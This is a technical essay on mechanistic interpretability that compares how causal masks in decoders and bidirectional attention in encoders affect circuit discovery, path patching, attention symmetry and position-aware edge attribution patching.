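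Suppose information starts at some token and ends at position *r* after *L* layers. In each layer it either stays where it is or moves to a position that reads it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes attention masks in this way, as graphs in which the number of steps in a path equals the number of layers. With three tokens, two layers and the output at position 3, a causal mask allows six sequences of positions:

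1→1→3, 1→2→3, 1→3→3, 2→2→3, 2→3→3, 3→3→3

An encoder allows these and three more:

2→1→3, 3→1→3, 3→2→3

Each of the extra sequences moves information to the left at some point. The decoder's sequences can never move left, so each one is a set of *L* positions chosen from 1 to *r*, with repeats allowed, and put in order. There are C(*r* + *L* − 1, *L*) of these, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. In the example, C(4, 2) = 6. In an encoder, each of the *L* positions before the last can be any of the *T* tokens, so there are *T*<sup>*L*</sup> sequences, or 3² = 9 in the example.

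The small difference between nine and six compounds with depth. For 20 tokens, 12 layers and an output at position 20, the decoder has C(31, 12) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ sequences. The encoder has 20¹² ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁵, which is 29 million times as many.

If the decoder's output is at its last token, the ratio is

*T*<sup>*L*</sup> / C(*T* + *L* − 1, *L*) = *L*! × *T*<sup>*L*</sup> / [*T*(*T* + 1)…(*T* + *L* − 1)]

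The fraction on the right approaches 1 as the input gets longer, so the ratio approaches *L*!. This is because almost every sequence in a long input visits *L* different positions, which can come in any of *L*! orders in an encoder but only from left to right in a decoder. For 12 layers the limit is 479,001,600, and the ratio reaches 88% of it at 512 tokens.

An estimate that ignores constant factors doesn't show this difference. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the number of gradient paths through *L* attention layers under a causal mask as O(*n*<sup>*L*</sup>) for *n* tokens. An encoder's count is also O(*n*<sup>*L*</sup>), because the factor of *L*! between the two counts doesn't depend on *n*.

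The mask also affects where the routes begin. Of the decoder's 141 million sequences in the 20-token example, 39% start at the first token and exactly one starts at the last. In the encoder, each token starts 5% of them. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a related result for a simplified decoder in which every token averages equally over the tokens it can read and there are no residual connections. After *H* layers, the influence of a token at relative position *x* (0 for the start of the input and 1 for the end) on the output is

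ρ(*x*) = (ln 1/*x*)<sup>*H* − 1</sup> / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, every token has the same influence. With two layers, a token 1% of the way into the input has an influence of 4.6, and one halfway along has 0.69. Without a mask, equal averaging would give every token the same influence at any depth. A trained model doesn't average equally, so the formula doesn't show which routes a particular decoder uses. It does show that a decoder's routes are weighted towards the start of the input even before training, and someone tracing an encoder has no such default to work from.

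The factor of 29 million includes every possible route, however weak, because softmax never gives an allowed token a weight of exactly zero. Most of these routes probably carry almost nothing. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with α-entmax, which can assign exact zeros, and fewer than five tokens on average then keep a nonzero weight in the first layer. Those models use a different attention function, but the result illustrates how far the number of possible routes can exceed the number in use.

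A decoder also has too many routes to check one by one. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can enter one of 12 heads through its query, key or value input, or bypass them all, which gives 37 options. It can also pass through the MLP or around it. Without counting token positions, that makes (37 × 2)¹² routes from the embedding to the output, or about 2.7 × 10²². An encoder of the same size has the same number.

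### Where the two inputs differ

The counts so far depend only on the model. Patching compares two runs, and a researcher can skip any edge that has the same value in both, because patching it can't affect the result.

In a decoder, every edge that starts before the first changed token is of this kind, because a vector's derivative with respect to any later position is zero, as *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows.

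In their version of the indirect object task, Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John". This is token 10 of the 15 in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a cold drink to", counting the comma as a token. Under a causal mask, only the keys and values at positions 10 to 15 can change. Six positions can attend to position 10 (including position 10 itself), five can attend to position 11, and so on down to one, which makes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 query-key pairs per head.

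In an encoder's first layer, only the changed token has a different key and value, and all 15 positions can attend to it. After that layer, the change may have affected every position, so from the second layer on, all 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of positions can carry a changed key or value, more than ten times as many as in the decoder.

The advantage holds only if the decoder researcher changes a late token. But Wang and colleagues replaced all three names, and the first is token 2 in this sentence.

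| First changed token | Pairs per head in the decoder | Pairs per head in the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 225 |
| 2 | 105 | 225 |
| 1 | 120 | 225 |

(The counts are for 15 tokens and apply from the second layer on.) The mask can therefore shrink the search by very different amounts for two research groups studying the same task in the same model. Another of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, Greater-Than, asks for a plausible end year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The last two digits of the start year are changed, at token 8 of 12, which leaves 15 pairs in a decoder and 144 in an encoder.

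A fair comparison has to include the edges that stay at one position. At the changed token, all 32,491 of them can differ. At every other position the change can reach, the 445 edges that come straight from the embedding stay the same and the remaining 32,046 can differ. Adding the attention edges, with separate figures for the first layer, gives these totals for the 15-token sentence:

- **Change at token 10:** 199,213 edges can carry a difference in the decoder and 542,887 in the encoder, a ratio of 2.7.
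- **Change at token 1:** 515,167 in the decoder and 542,887 in the encoder, a ratio of 1.05.

In the late-change case, a researcher can rule out 62% of a decoder's graph without running the model, but only 2% of an encoder's. This difference matters more in practice than the 6% by which the full graph grows at that length, and both result from the missing mask.

The effect is even stronger for routes. From token 10 to the output at token 15, a 12-layer decoder has C(16, 11) = 4,368 possible sequences of positions, few enough to list. An encoder has 15¹¹, or about 8.6 × 10¹². If the change is at token 1 instead, the decoder's number rises to about 4.5 million, while the encoder's stays the same.

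These are all upper limits, because an edge that can differ may differ by a negligible amount. To discard such edges, an encoder researcher has to either measure them first or hold the activations at some positions fixed, in which case the experiment ignores whatever passes through those positions.

### Where the output is read

Some edges near the output also drop out, because the output doesn't depend on them. If the output comes from one position, the last layer's heads and MLP matter only at that position. Each head still uses keys and values from every position but only one query, so *T* pairs per head remain in that layer. This holds for a decoder read at its last token and for an encoder read at [CLS] or at a single [MASK].

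This saving is limited to the last layer, because every position in the layer before it supplies keys and values to the final heads and so must stay in the graph. For 128 tokens and the 12-layer model, reading from one position cuts the encoder's graph from 8.9 million edges to 8.2 million and the decoder's from 6.6 million to 6.1 million. The ratio between them stays at about 1.35.

An embedding model that averages its final vectors gets no reduction, since every position contributes to the output. Its graph at 128 tokens is 1.46 times as large as that of a decoder read at its last token. The encoder also has more position sequences, *T*<sup>*L* + 1</sup> instead of *T*<sup>*L*</sup>, because they can now end at any position.

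The position of a single readout affects the size of the search in a decoder but not in an encoder. If a researcher reads a decoder at position 64 of 128, the causal mask rules out positions 65 to 128 in every layer. If [MASK] is at position 64 in an encoder, the tokens on both sides can still affect the prediction, and the number of paths to it is the same as for any other position. In a decoder, the causal mask also rules out positions before the first changed token.

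In the component graph, the output node has 157 incoming edges whether the model reads from one position or averages over all positions.

### How much of the graph a researcher has to test

The strength of this view depends on how finely the researcher separates token positions. Someone who patches each head at all positions together, as Chen and colleagues did in their gender study, works with the component graph. For a given receiver, such as the final residual stream, a model of this size has at most 144 heads to try as senders, with or without the mask. The claim that encoders require a larger search is therefore wrong for this method.

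The claim that removing the mask enlarges the search becomes reasonable when the researcher tests each sender separately at every position, with a receiver that can draw on all of them. For the 15-token sentence with a change at token 10, a decoder has 144 × 6 = 864 combinations of head and position worth testing, and an encoder has 144 × 15 = 2,160. The encoder takes 2.5 times as much work, which is inconvenient but manageable. If the change is at the first token, both models have 2,160 combinations.

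The huge ratios between route counts would matter only to someone who tested every route separately. Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues avoided this by working backwards from the output. Gradient-based approximations also avoid it, because the computation they need doesn't rise with the number of edges. The route counts better indicate how many explanations a researcher would have to exclude than how many experiments they would have to run. In an encoder, a signal from token 10 can pass through token 3 on its way to the output, which is impossible in the 15-token decoder. Patching at component level wouldn't reveal whether the signal took that route.

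## The case that two-way attention makes circuits harder to interpret

After finding a circuit, a researcher still has to explain what it does. A causal mask helps by ruling out many explanations before anyone runs an experiment. Researchers who study encoder circuits haven't argued at length that losing this help makes encoders harder to interpret, so the argument rests on how attention works and on measurements made for other purposes.

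### What the mask tells an analyst in advance

A decoder's residual stream holds nothing about later tokens, so an induction head's key at "Byron" in "Ada Byron met Ada" can't encode that "Ada" comes up again. Information can move from "Byron" to the final "Ada" but not back.

In an encoder, the residual stream at "Byron" may encode the repeat after a layer or two. A head that attends to "Byron" could be responding to the word before it, to the repeat, or to both, and only an experiment can distinguish these possibilities.

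The causal mask helps less towards the end of the input. At position *p* of *T* tokens, it excludes *T* − *p* tokens, which averages seven across the positions in a 15-token sentence. At the last token, where researchers studying decoders usually read the answer, it excludes none.

### A return trip in a three-token encoder

Suppose a model has three tokens and two layers, with one head per layer and no MLPs or normalisation. Each head attends equally to every token it may read and copies what it finds unchanged. If the embeddings are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the first layer produces these streams:

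| Position | Decoder | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*x*₁ | 4/3 *x*₁ + 1/3 *x*₂ + 1/3 *x*₃ |
| 2 | 1/2 *x*₁ + 3/2 *x*₂ | 1/3 *x*₁ + 4/3 *x*₂ + 1/3 *x*₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 *x*₁ + 1/3 *x*₂ + 4/3 *x*₃ | 1/3 *x*₁ + 1/3 *x*₂ + 4/3 *x*₃ |

Position 3 holds the same mixture in both models, so a patch there carries content from token 1 even in a decoder. The models differ at the other two positions. In the decoder, position 1 holds only token 1 and position 2 adds only token 2, so a researcher can work from left to right, accounting for one new token at a time. In the encoder, no position holds content from only one token.

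In the encoder's second layer, position 1 attends to position 3, which attended to position 1 in the first layer, so some of token 1's content returns to position 1. The final residual stream there is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, of which the route 1→3→1 contributes 1/9 *x*₁.

Now suppose a researcher reads the output at position 1, as with [CLS], and the two inputs differ by Δ₁ at token 1 and Δ₃ at token 3. Replacing the stream at position 3 after the first layer changes the output by

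1/3 × (1/3 Δ₁ + 4/3 Δ₃) = 1/9 Δ₁ + 4/9 Δ₃

If the two differences are equal, a fifth of the effect comes from token 1, although the patch was at position 3. The researcher can avoid this by changing only token 3, which makes Δ₁ zero. Every difference between the runs then originates at token 3, but its route is still unknown.

### What path patching separates

Path patching removes part of this mixture. If the sender is the first head's output at position 3 and the receiver is the second head's value input at the same position, the swap does not change token 3's own embedding. The output therefore changes by 1/9 Δ₁ + 1/9 Δ₃.

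The sender's output still combines two tokens, because a head writes a weighted sum of everything it reads. To isolate the return route, the researcher has to swap only the term of that sum that position 3 reads from position 1. That leaves 1/9 Δ₁. In a real model, this swap wouldn't capture all of token 1's influence, because changing its key also changes how much attention the other tokens receive.

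Other mixtures depend on what the researcher freezes. Suppose the receiver is a head in an added third layer. If the middle head stays frozen, the sender's change reaches the receiver only at the position of the swap. If the middle head recomputes, it can carry the change from position 3 to position 1, where the receiver may read it. A decoder's causal mask blocks that route even when the middle head recomputes.

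Freezing also stops at the receiver. In the last run of Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the model recomputes everything after the receiver, so in an encoder the change can spread to other positions and return before it reaches the output. This can't happen when the receiver is the final stream. There is little opportunity for it after the Relevance Scoring Heads that Lu and colleagues found in layer 10 of MiniLM, since only one attention layer follows them, but a change at a Matching Head in layer 0 can spread and return through eleven more layers.

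MLPs can combine features from different tokens in a way that patching a different path can't separate. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs 1 when features from tokens 1 and 3 are both present, and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing both. The separate effects add up to 2 while the joint effect is 1, so there is no unique way to divide the credit. Decoders have the same problem, but the causal mask limits which tokens' features can be combined at a given position.

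### Why training without a mask favours symmetric scores

When two tokens attend to each other, an attention map doesn't show which of the two messages matters. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, give a reason to expect such pairs in encoders. They combine the query and key matrices into one matrix, *W* = *W*<sub>q</sub>*W*<sub>k</sub>ᵀ. Apart from a constant factor, the raw score with which token *i* attends to token *j* is then

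score(*i*, *j*) = *xᵢ*ᵀ *W* *xⱼ*

If *W* is symmetric, meaning that it equals its own transpose, then score(*i*, *j*) = score(*j*, *i*) for any two tokens.

Saponati and colleagues show that when a model uses token *j* to predict token *i*, training adds a multiple of *xᵢxⱼ*ᵀ to *W*. The multiplier *βᵢⱼ* measures token *j*'s contribution to the prediction error. In bidirectional training, each token can help predict the other, so the pair adds

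*βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ*ᵀ + *βⱼᵢ xⱼxᵢ*ᵀ

The second matrix is the transpose of the first, so the sum is nearly symmetric if the two multipliers are similar. Autoregressive training (learning to predict the next token) produces only one of the two terms, because the model never uses later tokens to predict earlier ones.

The same analysis predicts that autoregressive training makes *W* directional. A token at position *k* of *N* helps predict *N* − *k* later tokens and is predicted from *k* − 1 earlier ones. At position 2 of 10, those numbers are eight and one. Tokens that tend to come early therefore serve mostly as context. Under assumptions about how the embeddings vary, Saponati and colleagues derive that *W* then has more very large columns than very large rows. A large column gives one feature of the token being read an outsized influence on the score. If every token were equally likely at every position,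 the two numbers would be equal on average, so this result depends on word order as well as on the mask.

The derivation leaves out the softmax, biases and layer normalisation. It also only partly fits masked language models, which predict only the hidden tokens and so use a pair in both directions only when both tokens are hidden. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about 25% of updates are symmetric at typical masking rates of 15% to 30%. Their formula for the ratio of symmetric to other updates is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of hidden tokens. At BERT's rate of 15%, this gives 18%. The theory therefore predicts that a trained encoder should have some symmetry, but not how much.

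### How symmetric trained models are

To measure symmetry, Saponati and colleagues split a matrix *M* into a symmetric part, *S* = (*M* + *M*ᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part, *K* = (*M* − *M*ᵀ)/2, whose entries change sign when one swaps rows and columns. If ‖*M*‖² is the sum of the squared entries, the score is

symmetry = (‖*S*‖² − ‖*K*‖²) / ‖*M*‖²

It ranges from −1 for a fully skew-symmetric matrix to 1 for a fully symmetric one, and a large random matrix scores close to 0. (The published definition has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts the range that Saponati and colleagues state and prove. If they also used that factor in their measurements, every value below should be halved, but the ranking of the models would not change.)

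Take this matrix as an example:

| *M* | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 4 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 1 |

The symmetric part has 1 on the diagonal and 2.5 in the other two cells, so ‖*S*‖² = 14.5. The skew-symmetric part has 1.5 and −1.5 off the diagonal, so ‖*K*‖² = 4.5. The score is (14.5 − 4.5)/19 ≈ 0.53.

BERT-base has a median of 0.51 across its layers, close to this example's value, but attention in the example is far from two-way. If two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first token's attention score for the second is 4, and the second's score for the first is 1. After a softmax over these two tokens, 95% of the first token's attention goes to the second, and 50% of the second's goes to the first.

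The table gives each model's median symmetry and directionality across layers. Directionality compares unusually large rows with unusually large columns, and a negative value means the columns dominate.

| Model | Attention | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Bidirectional | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | Bidirectional | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| BERT-large | Bidirectional | 0.44 | −0.03 |
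| ModernBERT-base | Bidirectional | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT | Causal | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| DistilGPT2 | Causal | 0.19 | −0.51 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Causal | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Causal | 0.00 | −0.65 or 0.01 |

The BERT models are clearly more symmetric than the GPT and Llama models, except for ModernBERT, which scores about the same as LLaMA2-13B and slightly below DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2. An argument that relies on symmetric attention is therefore much weaker for ModernBERT than for BERT.

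The directionality results are less consistent. BERT-tiny has a more negative value than GPT-2, and Saponati and colleagues list LLaMA3-8B twice with very different values. These entries don't fit their description of decoders as more directional across all the models they considered.

Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer models with the same architecture and data as either encoders or decoders, and the encoders became more symmetric. This controls for differences such as BERT's normalisation, but the mask and the training objective still changed together. They also found that in models that join an encoder to a decoder, such as T5, the encoder half was more symmetric even though both halves learn from the same prediction task. This suggests that the objective alone doesn't explain the difference.

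Symmetry also seems to help encoders learn, to a limited extent. When Saponati and colleagues initialized 12-layer encoders with symmetric matrices, training was 20% and 35% faster on two datasets and no faster on a third. The matrices stayed more symmetric than those in randomly initialized encoders, but they became less symmetric during training, so trained encoders evidently use some asymmetry.

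### From symmetric scores to attention links

Saponati and colleagues present their findings as an aid to interpretability, but one can also infer a problem from them. If raw scores are symmetric, a strong link from one token to another implies an equally strong link back, so a researcher can't tell from the attention map which token is sending information.

The appended query word and its earlier copies are a real example of such a pair, since they attend to each other in TAS-B's early heads. The map alone doesn't show whether the later layers use the message that arrives at the new copy, the one that arrives at the old copies, or both.

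The inference fails for many links, however. One reason is that the table scores whole layers, and Saponati and colleagues sum the heads' matrices to get each layer's *W*. For example, one head might have a single nonzero entry, a 1 in row 1 and column 2, and another might have only a 1 in row 2 and column 1. Each head works in one direction only and scores 0, but their sum is symmetric and scores 1. The asymmetries of a head that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the next could partly cancel in this way, so a symmetric layer may consist of one-way heads.

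Softmax can also turn equal scores into unequal attention, because it rescales each token's row separately. Suppose that in a three-token sequence, tokens 1 and 2 score each other at 2, tokens 2 and 3 score each other at 4, and all other scores are 0. Then 79% of token 1's attention goes to token 2, but only 12% of token 2's attention goes to token 1, because most of the rest goes to token 3.

Whether a symmetric *W* gives equal scores in both directions also depends on how the model represents position. BERT adds position embeddings to the residual stream, so they are part of *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*, and the scores stay symmetric. A head with a symmetric *W* can then prefer the previous token to the next one at every position only if the scores between neighbours keep falling from the start of the input to the end. Tokens 1 and 2 might score each other at 3, tokens 2 and 3 at 2, and tokens 3 and 4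 at 1. A strong preference is hard to sustain this way over a long input. Rotary embeddings, which Llama and ModernBERT use, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpretability, points out that attention scores then depend on positional information that isn't in the residual stream. A symmetric *W* therefore no longer guarantees symmetric scores.

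Asymmetric attention is useful for modeling language. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) uses the sentence "the bank approved the loan" to show that a symmetric measure of association can link "bank" with "loan" but can't indicate which of them did the approving. Separate query and key matrices allow the attention score between two words to differ by direction.

Finally, tokens 1 and 3 can attend to each other equally and still receive different information. The OV matrices give position 1 a transformed version of token 3, and position 3 a transformed version of token 1. A later head may read only one of these vectors. The attention map shows both attention weights but not which vector the rest of the model uses.

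### Attention that moves between positions

An attention map is also less useful if the important positions keep changing. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, report such changes in LLaDA and Dream. These are masked diffusion models, which start from a sequence of mask tokens and fill it in over many steps. Each step is a forward pass without a causal mask, although the models aren't encoders in the ordinary sense.

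In Llama and Qwen, the decoders Dai and colleagues used for comparison, the start-of-text token is an attention sink, meaning that it absorbs a large share of attention throughout the model. The first token is a natural candidate because the causal mask lets every other token attend to it. In LLaDA and Dream, the positions that attract the most attention receive a smaller share, and they move. On one question, they moved in layer 0 from around position 17 to position 34 after step 14 and to position 46 after step 26. Attention in layer 31 concentrated on different positions.

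Most of these positions carry little content of their own, since 61% are newlines and 29% are end-of-text tokens. Dai and colleagues suggest that early layers use such tokens to organise the sequence, while deeper layers attend more to meaningful words.

Dai and colleagues estimated where information goes by averaging each layer's attention over all heads, giving the residual connection equal weight, and multiplying the resulting matrices across layers. They applied this to questions with ten documents, one of which contained the answer. When they moved that document from first to fifth to tenth place, the strongest flow in LLaDA moved with it, while the strongest flow in Llama stayed at the start-of-text token.

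This fits the view that a bidirectional model's routes depend heavily on where the evidence is. But averaging over heads hides which head makes a connection, and multiplying attention weights ignores what the OV matrices write. Dai and colleagues did no patching, so they haven't shown that LLaDA used the routes they measured to get its answers. They also found that accuracy depended less on the document's position in the diffusion models than in Llama and Qwen. Routes that adapt to the evidence could explain this, but so could differences in training.

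Other work suggests that removing the causal mask isn't enough by itself to make attention sinks move. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks move in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B but are mostly static in MMaDA-8B, which also has bidirectional attention. In Dream, the sinks often start at the rightmost masked token and shift left as the model fills in words, whatever those words are. BERT processes its input in one pass, so its sinks can't move between steps, although its attention can still vary with the layer and the input.

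The more important problem for an analyst is that heavily attended positions may not matter much. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masking the top sinks in masked diffusion models causes only minor drops in performance, whereas removing sinks can severely harm autoregressive models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) finds that the moving sink token has the smallest norm of any token. A researcher who chose senders by attention weight would spend a lot of time on positions, such as newlines, that may have little effect.

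### How causal tests recover direction

The best reply to the pessimistic view is that path patching can identify the sender without an attention map. In the three-token encoder, every attention weight is 1/3, so the map doesn't show direction. Suppose a researcher changes only token 3, reads the output at position 1, and swaps the first head's output at one position at a time. The output changes by 4/9 Δ₃ for the swap at position 1 and by 1/9 Δ₃ for each of the other two. So most of the first head's effect comes through its output at position 1, and the rest comes through positions 2 and 3.

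In the second head, positions 1 and 3 also attend to each other equally, but only the information the head moves into position 1 matters. Swapping its output at position 3 has no effect because no later layer can carry the change to position 1.

The same approach would settle the question about TAS-B. A researcher could swap an early head's output only at the appended word, then only at the earlier copies, and measure each swap's effect on the later heads. Chen and colleagues used activation patching on whole heads, which doesn't distinguish the two messages.

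In MiniLM, the later steps of the circuit suggest that the useful message for them is the one that arrives at the query tokens, since [CLS] collects the Matching Heads' results mainly from those tokens. The document tokens may also receive a message, but the Relevance Scoring Heads mostly don't read it there.

If attention shifts between steps, the positions being tested have to be updated too. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does this for another kind of diffusion model by finding the most-attended positions separately for each head and step, then suppressing them while the model runs. A researcher tracing paths in LLaDA would likewise have to choose senders and receivers again at each step.

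A causal mask prevents information from moving from later tokens to earlier ones on every input, whereas causal tests show direction only for the inputs and routes that the researcher tested. The tests can also show that a model uses both directions, as when a query token gathers information from the document in one layer and sends it back in the next. "The head reads the query" is then too vague a description, because the query positions also hold document content. The researcher has to specify what they hold at each layer.

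## Does an encoder circuit need to record token positions?

A researcher can score an edge once for the whole input or separately at each token position. An encoder's graph is larger than a decoder's only when the researcher scores edges separately at each position.

The smaller graph doesn't record which way information moves. If it contains an edge into a head's value input, that head may move information left, right or in both directions. Information in a decoder can move only to the right, so the missing detail matters less there. In an encoder, a circuit that copies a name from the left and one that copies it from the right can have the same edges.

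Leaving out token positions can also distort comparisons between circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that two kinds of input may use the same edge at different positions. A circuit found on one kind without recording positions includes that edge at every position, so it may work better on the other kind than a position-specific circuit would.

Researchers who trace circuits by hand often get positions from attention maps, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2. Haklay and colleagues object that this doesn't scale and is prone to human bias, and that strong attention may not indicate a causal connection. They developed an automatic alternative.

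### Estimating an edge's effect with a gradient

Their method extends edge attribution patching, which comes from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023). Ordinary patching replaces what a sender *u* passes to a receiver *v* and runs the model again to see how a measure *M*, such as the logit difference, changes. Edge attribution patching estimates the change instead:

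effect of the edge from *u* to *v* ≈ (*z*′<sub>u</sub> − *z*<sub>u</sub>) · ∇<sub>v</sub>*M*

Here *z*<sub>u</sub> is the sender's output on the clean input and *z*′<sub>u</sub> is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient ∇<sub>v</sub>*M* gives how fast *M* changes as each entry of the receiver's input increases. If the sender's output changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the gradient is (3, 1), the estimate is −1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = −2. The estimate is exact only if *M* changes linearly between the two values.

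The researcher then ranks all edges by absolute score and keeps the top *k*. This fails if the gradient is zero, as it is when *M* is the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It can't be negative and is zero before any patching, so it is at its minimum on the clean run. Syed and colleagues used task-specific measures to avoid this.

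### What a single score per edge can hide

A position-agnostic method sums an edge's scores across positions, which Haklay and colleagues say can cause two problems, cancellation and overestimation. In their illustration of cancellation, an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, so its total is 0 and it ranks below an edge with scores of 1 and 3. Overestimation occurs when small effects at many positions outweigh a large effect at one. For example, an edge with scores of 1.5 and 1.5 ranks above an edge with scores of 2 and 0.

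They measured both effects in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. To measure cancellation, they compared a ranking that ignores signs with one that lets positions cancel within each example. To measure overestimation, they compared the sum of the absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any one position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three subsets of the data. The table shows the share of the top edges that differed between rankings.

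| Edges kept | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The top 1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges is about 325, so cancellation changes about 56 of them, compared with 13 in the control. The overestimation figures are harder to interpret because neither ranking is clearly correct. An edge with moderate effects at ten positions may well matter more than an edge with a large effect at a single position.

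These rankings use ordinary edge attribution patching, in which the sender and receiver are at the same position. They can show cancellation between the positions a head writes to, but showing cancellation between the tokens it reads at one position requires separate edges for attention.

### Position-aware edge attribution patching

Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching, adds edges that connect the same attention head at two positions. Suppose the head reads from source position *s* and writes at position *t*. Its output at *t* is

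*z*<sub>t</sub> = *W*<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>s ≤ t</sub> *a*<sub>ts</sub> *v*<sub>s</sub>

where *v*<sub>s</sub> is the value at *s* and *W*<sub>O</sub> is the output matrix. The attention weights *a*<sub>ts</sub> come from a softmax of the scores *q*<sub>t</sub> · *k*<sub>s</sub> / √*d* over all sources up to *t*, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The condition *s* ≤ *t* is the causal mask.

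Each pair of positions has a value edge, a key edge and a query edge. To score one of them, the method recomputes the head's output with a single replacement, where a prime marks a value from the corrupted run:

| Edge | Score for source *s* | Value from source *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Value | *q*<sub>t</sub> · *k*<sub>s</sub> / √*d* | *v*′<sub>s</sub> |
| Key | *q*<sub>t</sub> · *k*′<sub>s</sub> / √*d* | *v*<sub>s</sub> |
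| Query | *q*′<sub>t</sub> · *k*<sub>s</sub> / √*d* | *v*<sub>s</sub> |

All other sources keep their clean scores and values. Replacing the query this way is artificial, since a head uses the same query for every source, but it allows a separate query score for each pair of positions.

The new output, *z*′<sub>t</sub>, then goes into the same kind of estimate as before:

effect of the attention edge ≈ (*z*′<sub>t</sub> − *z*<sub>t</sub>) · ∇<sub>z<sub>t</sub></sub>*M*

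The method computes the softmax exactly, so the approximation covers only what happens after the head writes its output.

Haklay and colleagues start from the output at the last token and repeatedly add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. They then remove any node that has no route from the embeddings. Keeping the highest-scoring edges without these steps could leave fragments with no route from input to output.

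### Smaller circuits in GPT-2 small

Haklay and colleagues first tested the method on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, using 500 examples to find the circuit and 500 to evaluate it. They reported the usual faithfulness and a stricter metric, "hard faithfulness", which measures whether the circuit and the full model predict the same token. Position-aware circuits achieved similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges. On the indirect object task, these circuits also reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes, in both GPT-2 small and the larger decoder Llama-3-8B.

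Part of this saving comes from the comparison itself, because a position-agnostic circuit has to include each of its edges at every position. On a 12-token Greater-Than prompt, if an edge matters at only one position, the circuit also includes 11 copies that don't matter. The result shows that GPT-2 small can do without most of these copies, but not that the position-agnostic circuit contained the wrong components.

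An encoder has more copies to discard because its attention edges run in both directions. The decoder results don't show whether an encoder could also work without most of them.

### Extending the formulas to an encoder

Haklay and colleagues define their attention edges for autoregressive models, and they did not test the following extension. In an encoder with *T* tokens, the source can be at any position, so the head's output becomes

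*z*<sub>t</sub> = *W*<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>s = 1…T</sub> *a*<sub>ts</sub> *v*<sub>s</sub>

and the softmax also covers all *T* positions. The three replacements and the final estimate stay the same. Edges with *s* < *t* carry information to the right, and those with *s* > *t* carry it to the left.

The graph also needs to change. Haklay and colleagues give each head one node per position and draw attention edges between those nodes. In a decoder, these edges never point left, so two positions can't point to each other. In an encoder, a head's node at position 1 would have an edge to its node at position 3 and another edge back, so the graph would contain a cycle, although the forward pass has none.

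One way to remove the cycle is to split each node into an input node and an output node. The input node holds the query, key and value that the head computes from the incoming stream at that position. The output node holds what the head writes there. Every attention edge then leads from an input node to an output node, so these edges can't form a cycle.

BERT's normalisation also affects edges that stay at one position. The estimate for these edges assumes that a change in the sender's output reaches the receiver's input unaltered, but BERT rescales the stream between the two. A researcher would have to pass the change through those normalisation steps before multiplying it by the gradient. The attention-edge estimate avoids this problem because it uses the gradient at the head's output, which already includes the later normalisation.

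Finally, the search for a circuit would start from the encoder's readout position or positions instead of the last token.

### Comparing inputs of different lengths

Scores at individual positions are easy to average if every prompt follows one template, but in ordinary text the fifth token may be a subject in one sentence and a verb in the next. Haklay and colleagues address this with schemas, which divide each input into consecutive spans with defined roles. A schema might label "war" as the subject in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the longer span "Black Plague" as the subject in another sentence.

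The method scores edges between individual tokens first. It then builds an abstract graph with one position per span and gives each edge in that graph the score

*g*(edge) = average over examples of Σ (scores of the token-level edges it covers)

To test the resulting circuit on a particular sentence, the method expands each abstract edge into all the token-level edges it covers.

The sum keeps the signs, so effects inside a span can still cancel. In an encoder, the schema would also hide some of the routing. If the two tokens of "Black Plague" attend to each other, it would combine the leftward and rightward edges into one edge from the subject span to itself. It would still distinguish messages between different spans. For a cross-encoder like the MiniLM model that Lu and colleagues studied, a schema could label the query and document separately and show which received information from the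 other.

The choice of spans affects how faithful the circuits are. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose schemas from sample prompts, with and without information about which tokens most influenced the model under study. On Greater-Than, the schema proposed without this information put all four digits of the start year in one span, and its smaller circuits were less faithful. The schema proposed with the information separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did, and its circuits were about as faithful as the human schema's.

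Schemas also require the spans to appear in the same order in every example, so "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the version beginning "When John and Mary" needed separate datasets. In a decoder, the second name's position can attend to the first's but not the reverse, so the edge between the two roles changes direction when the names swap order.

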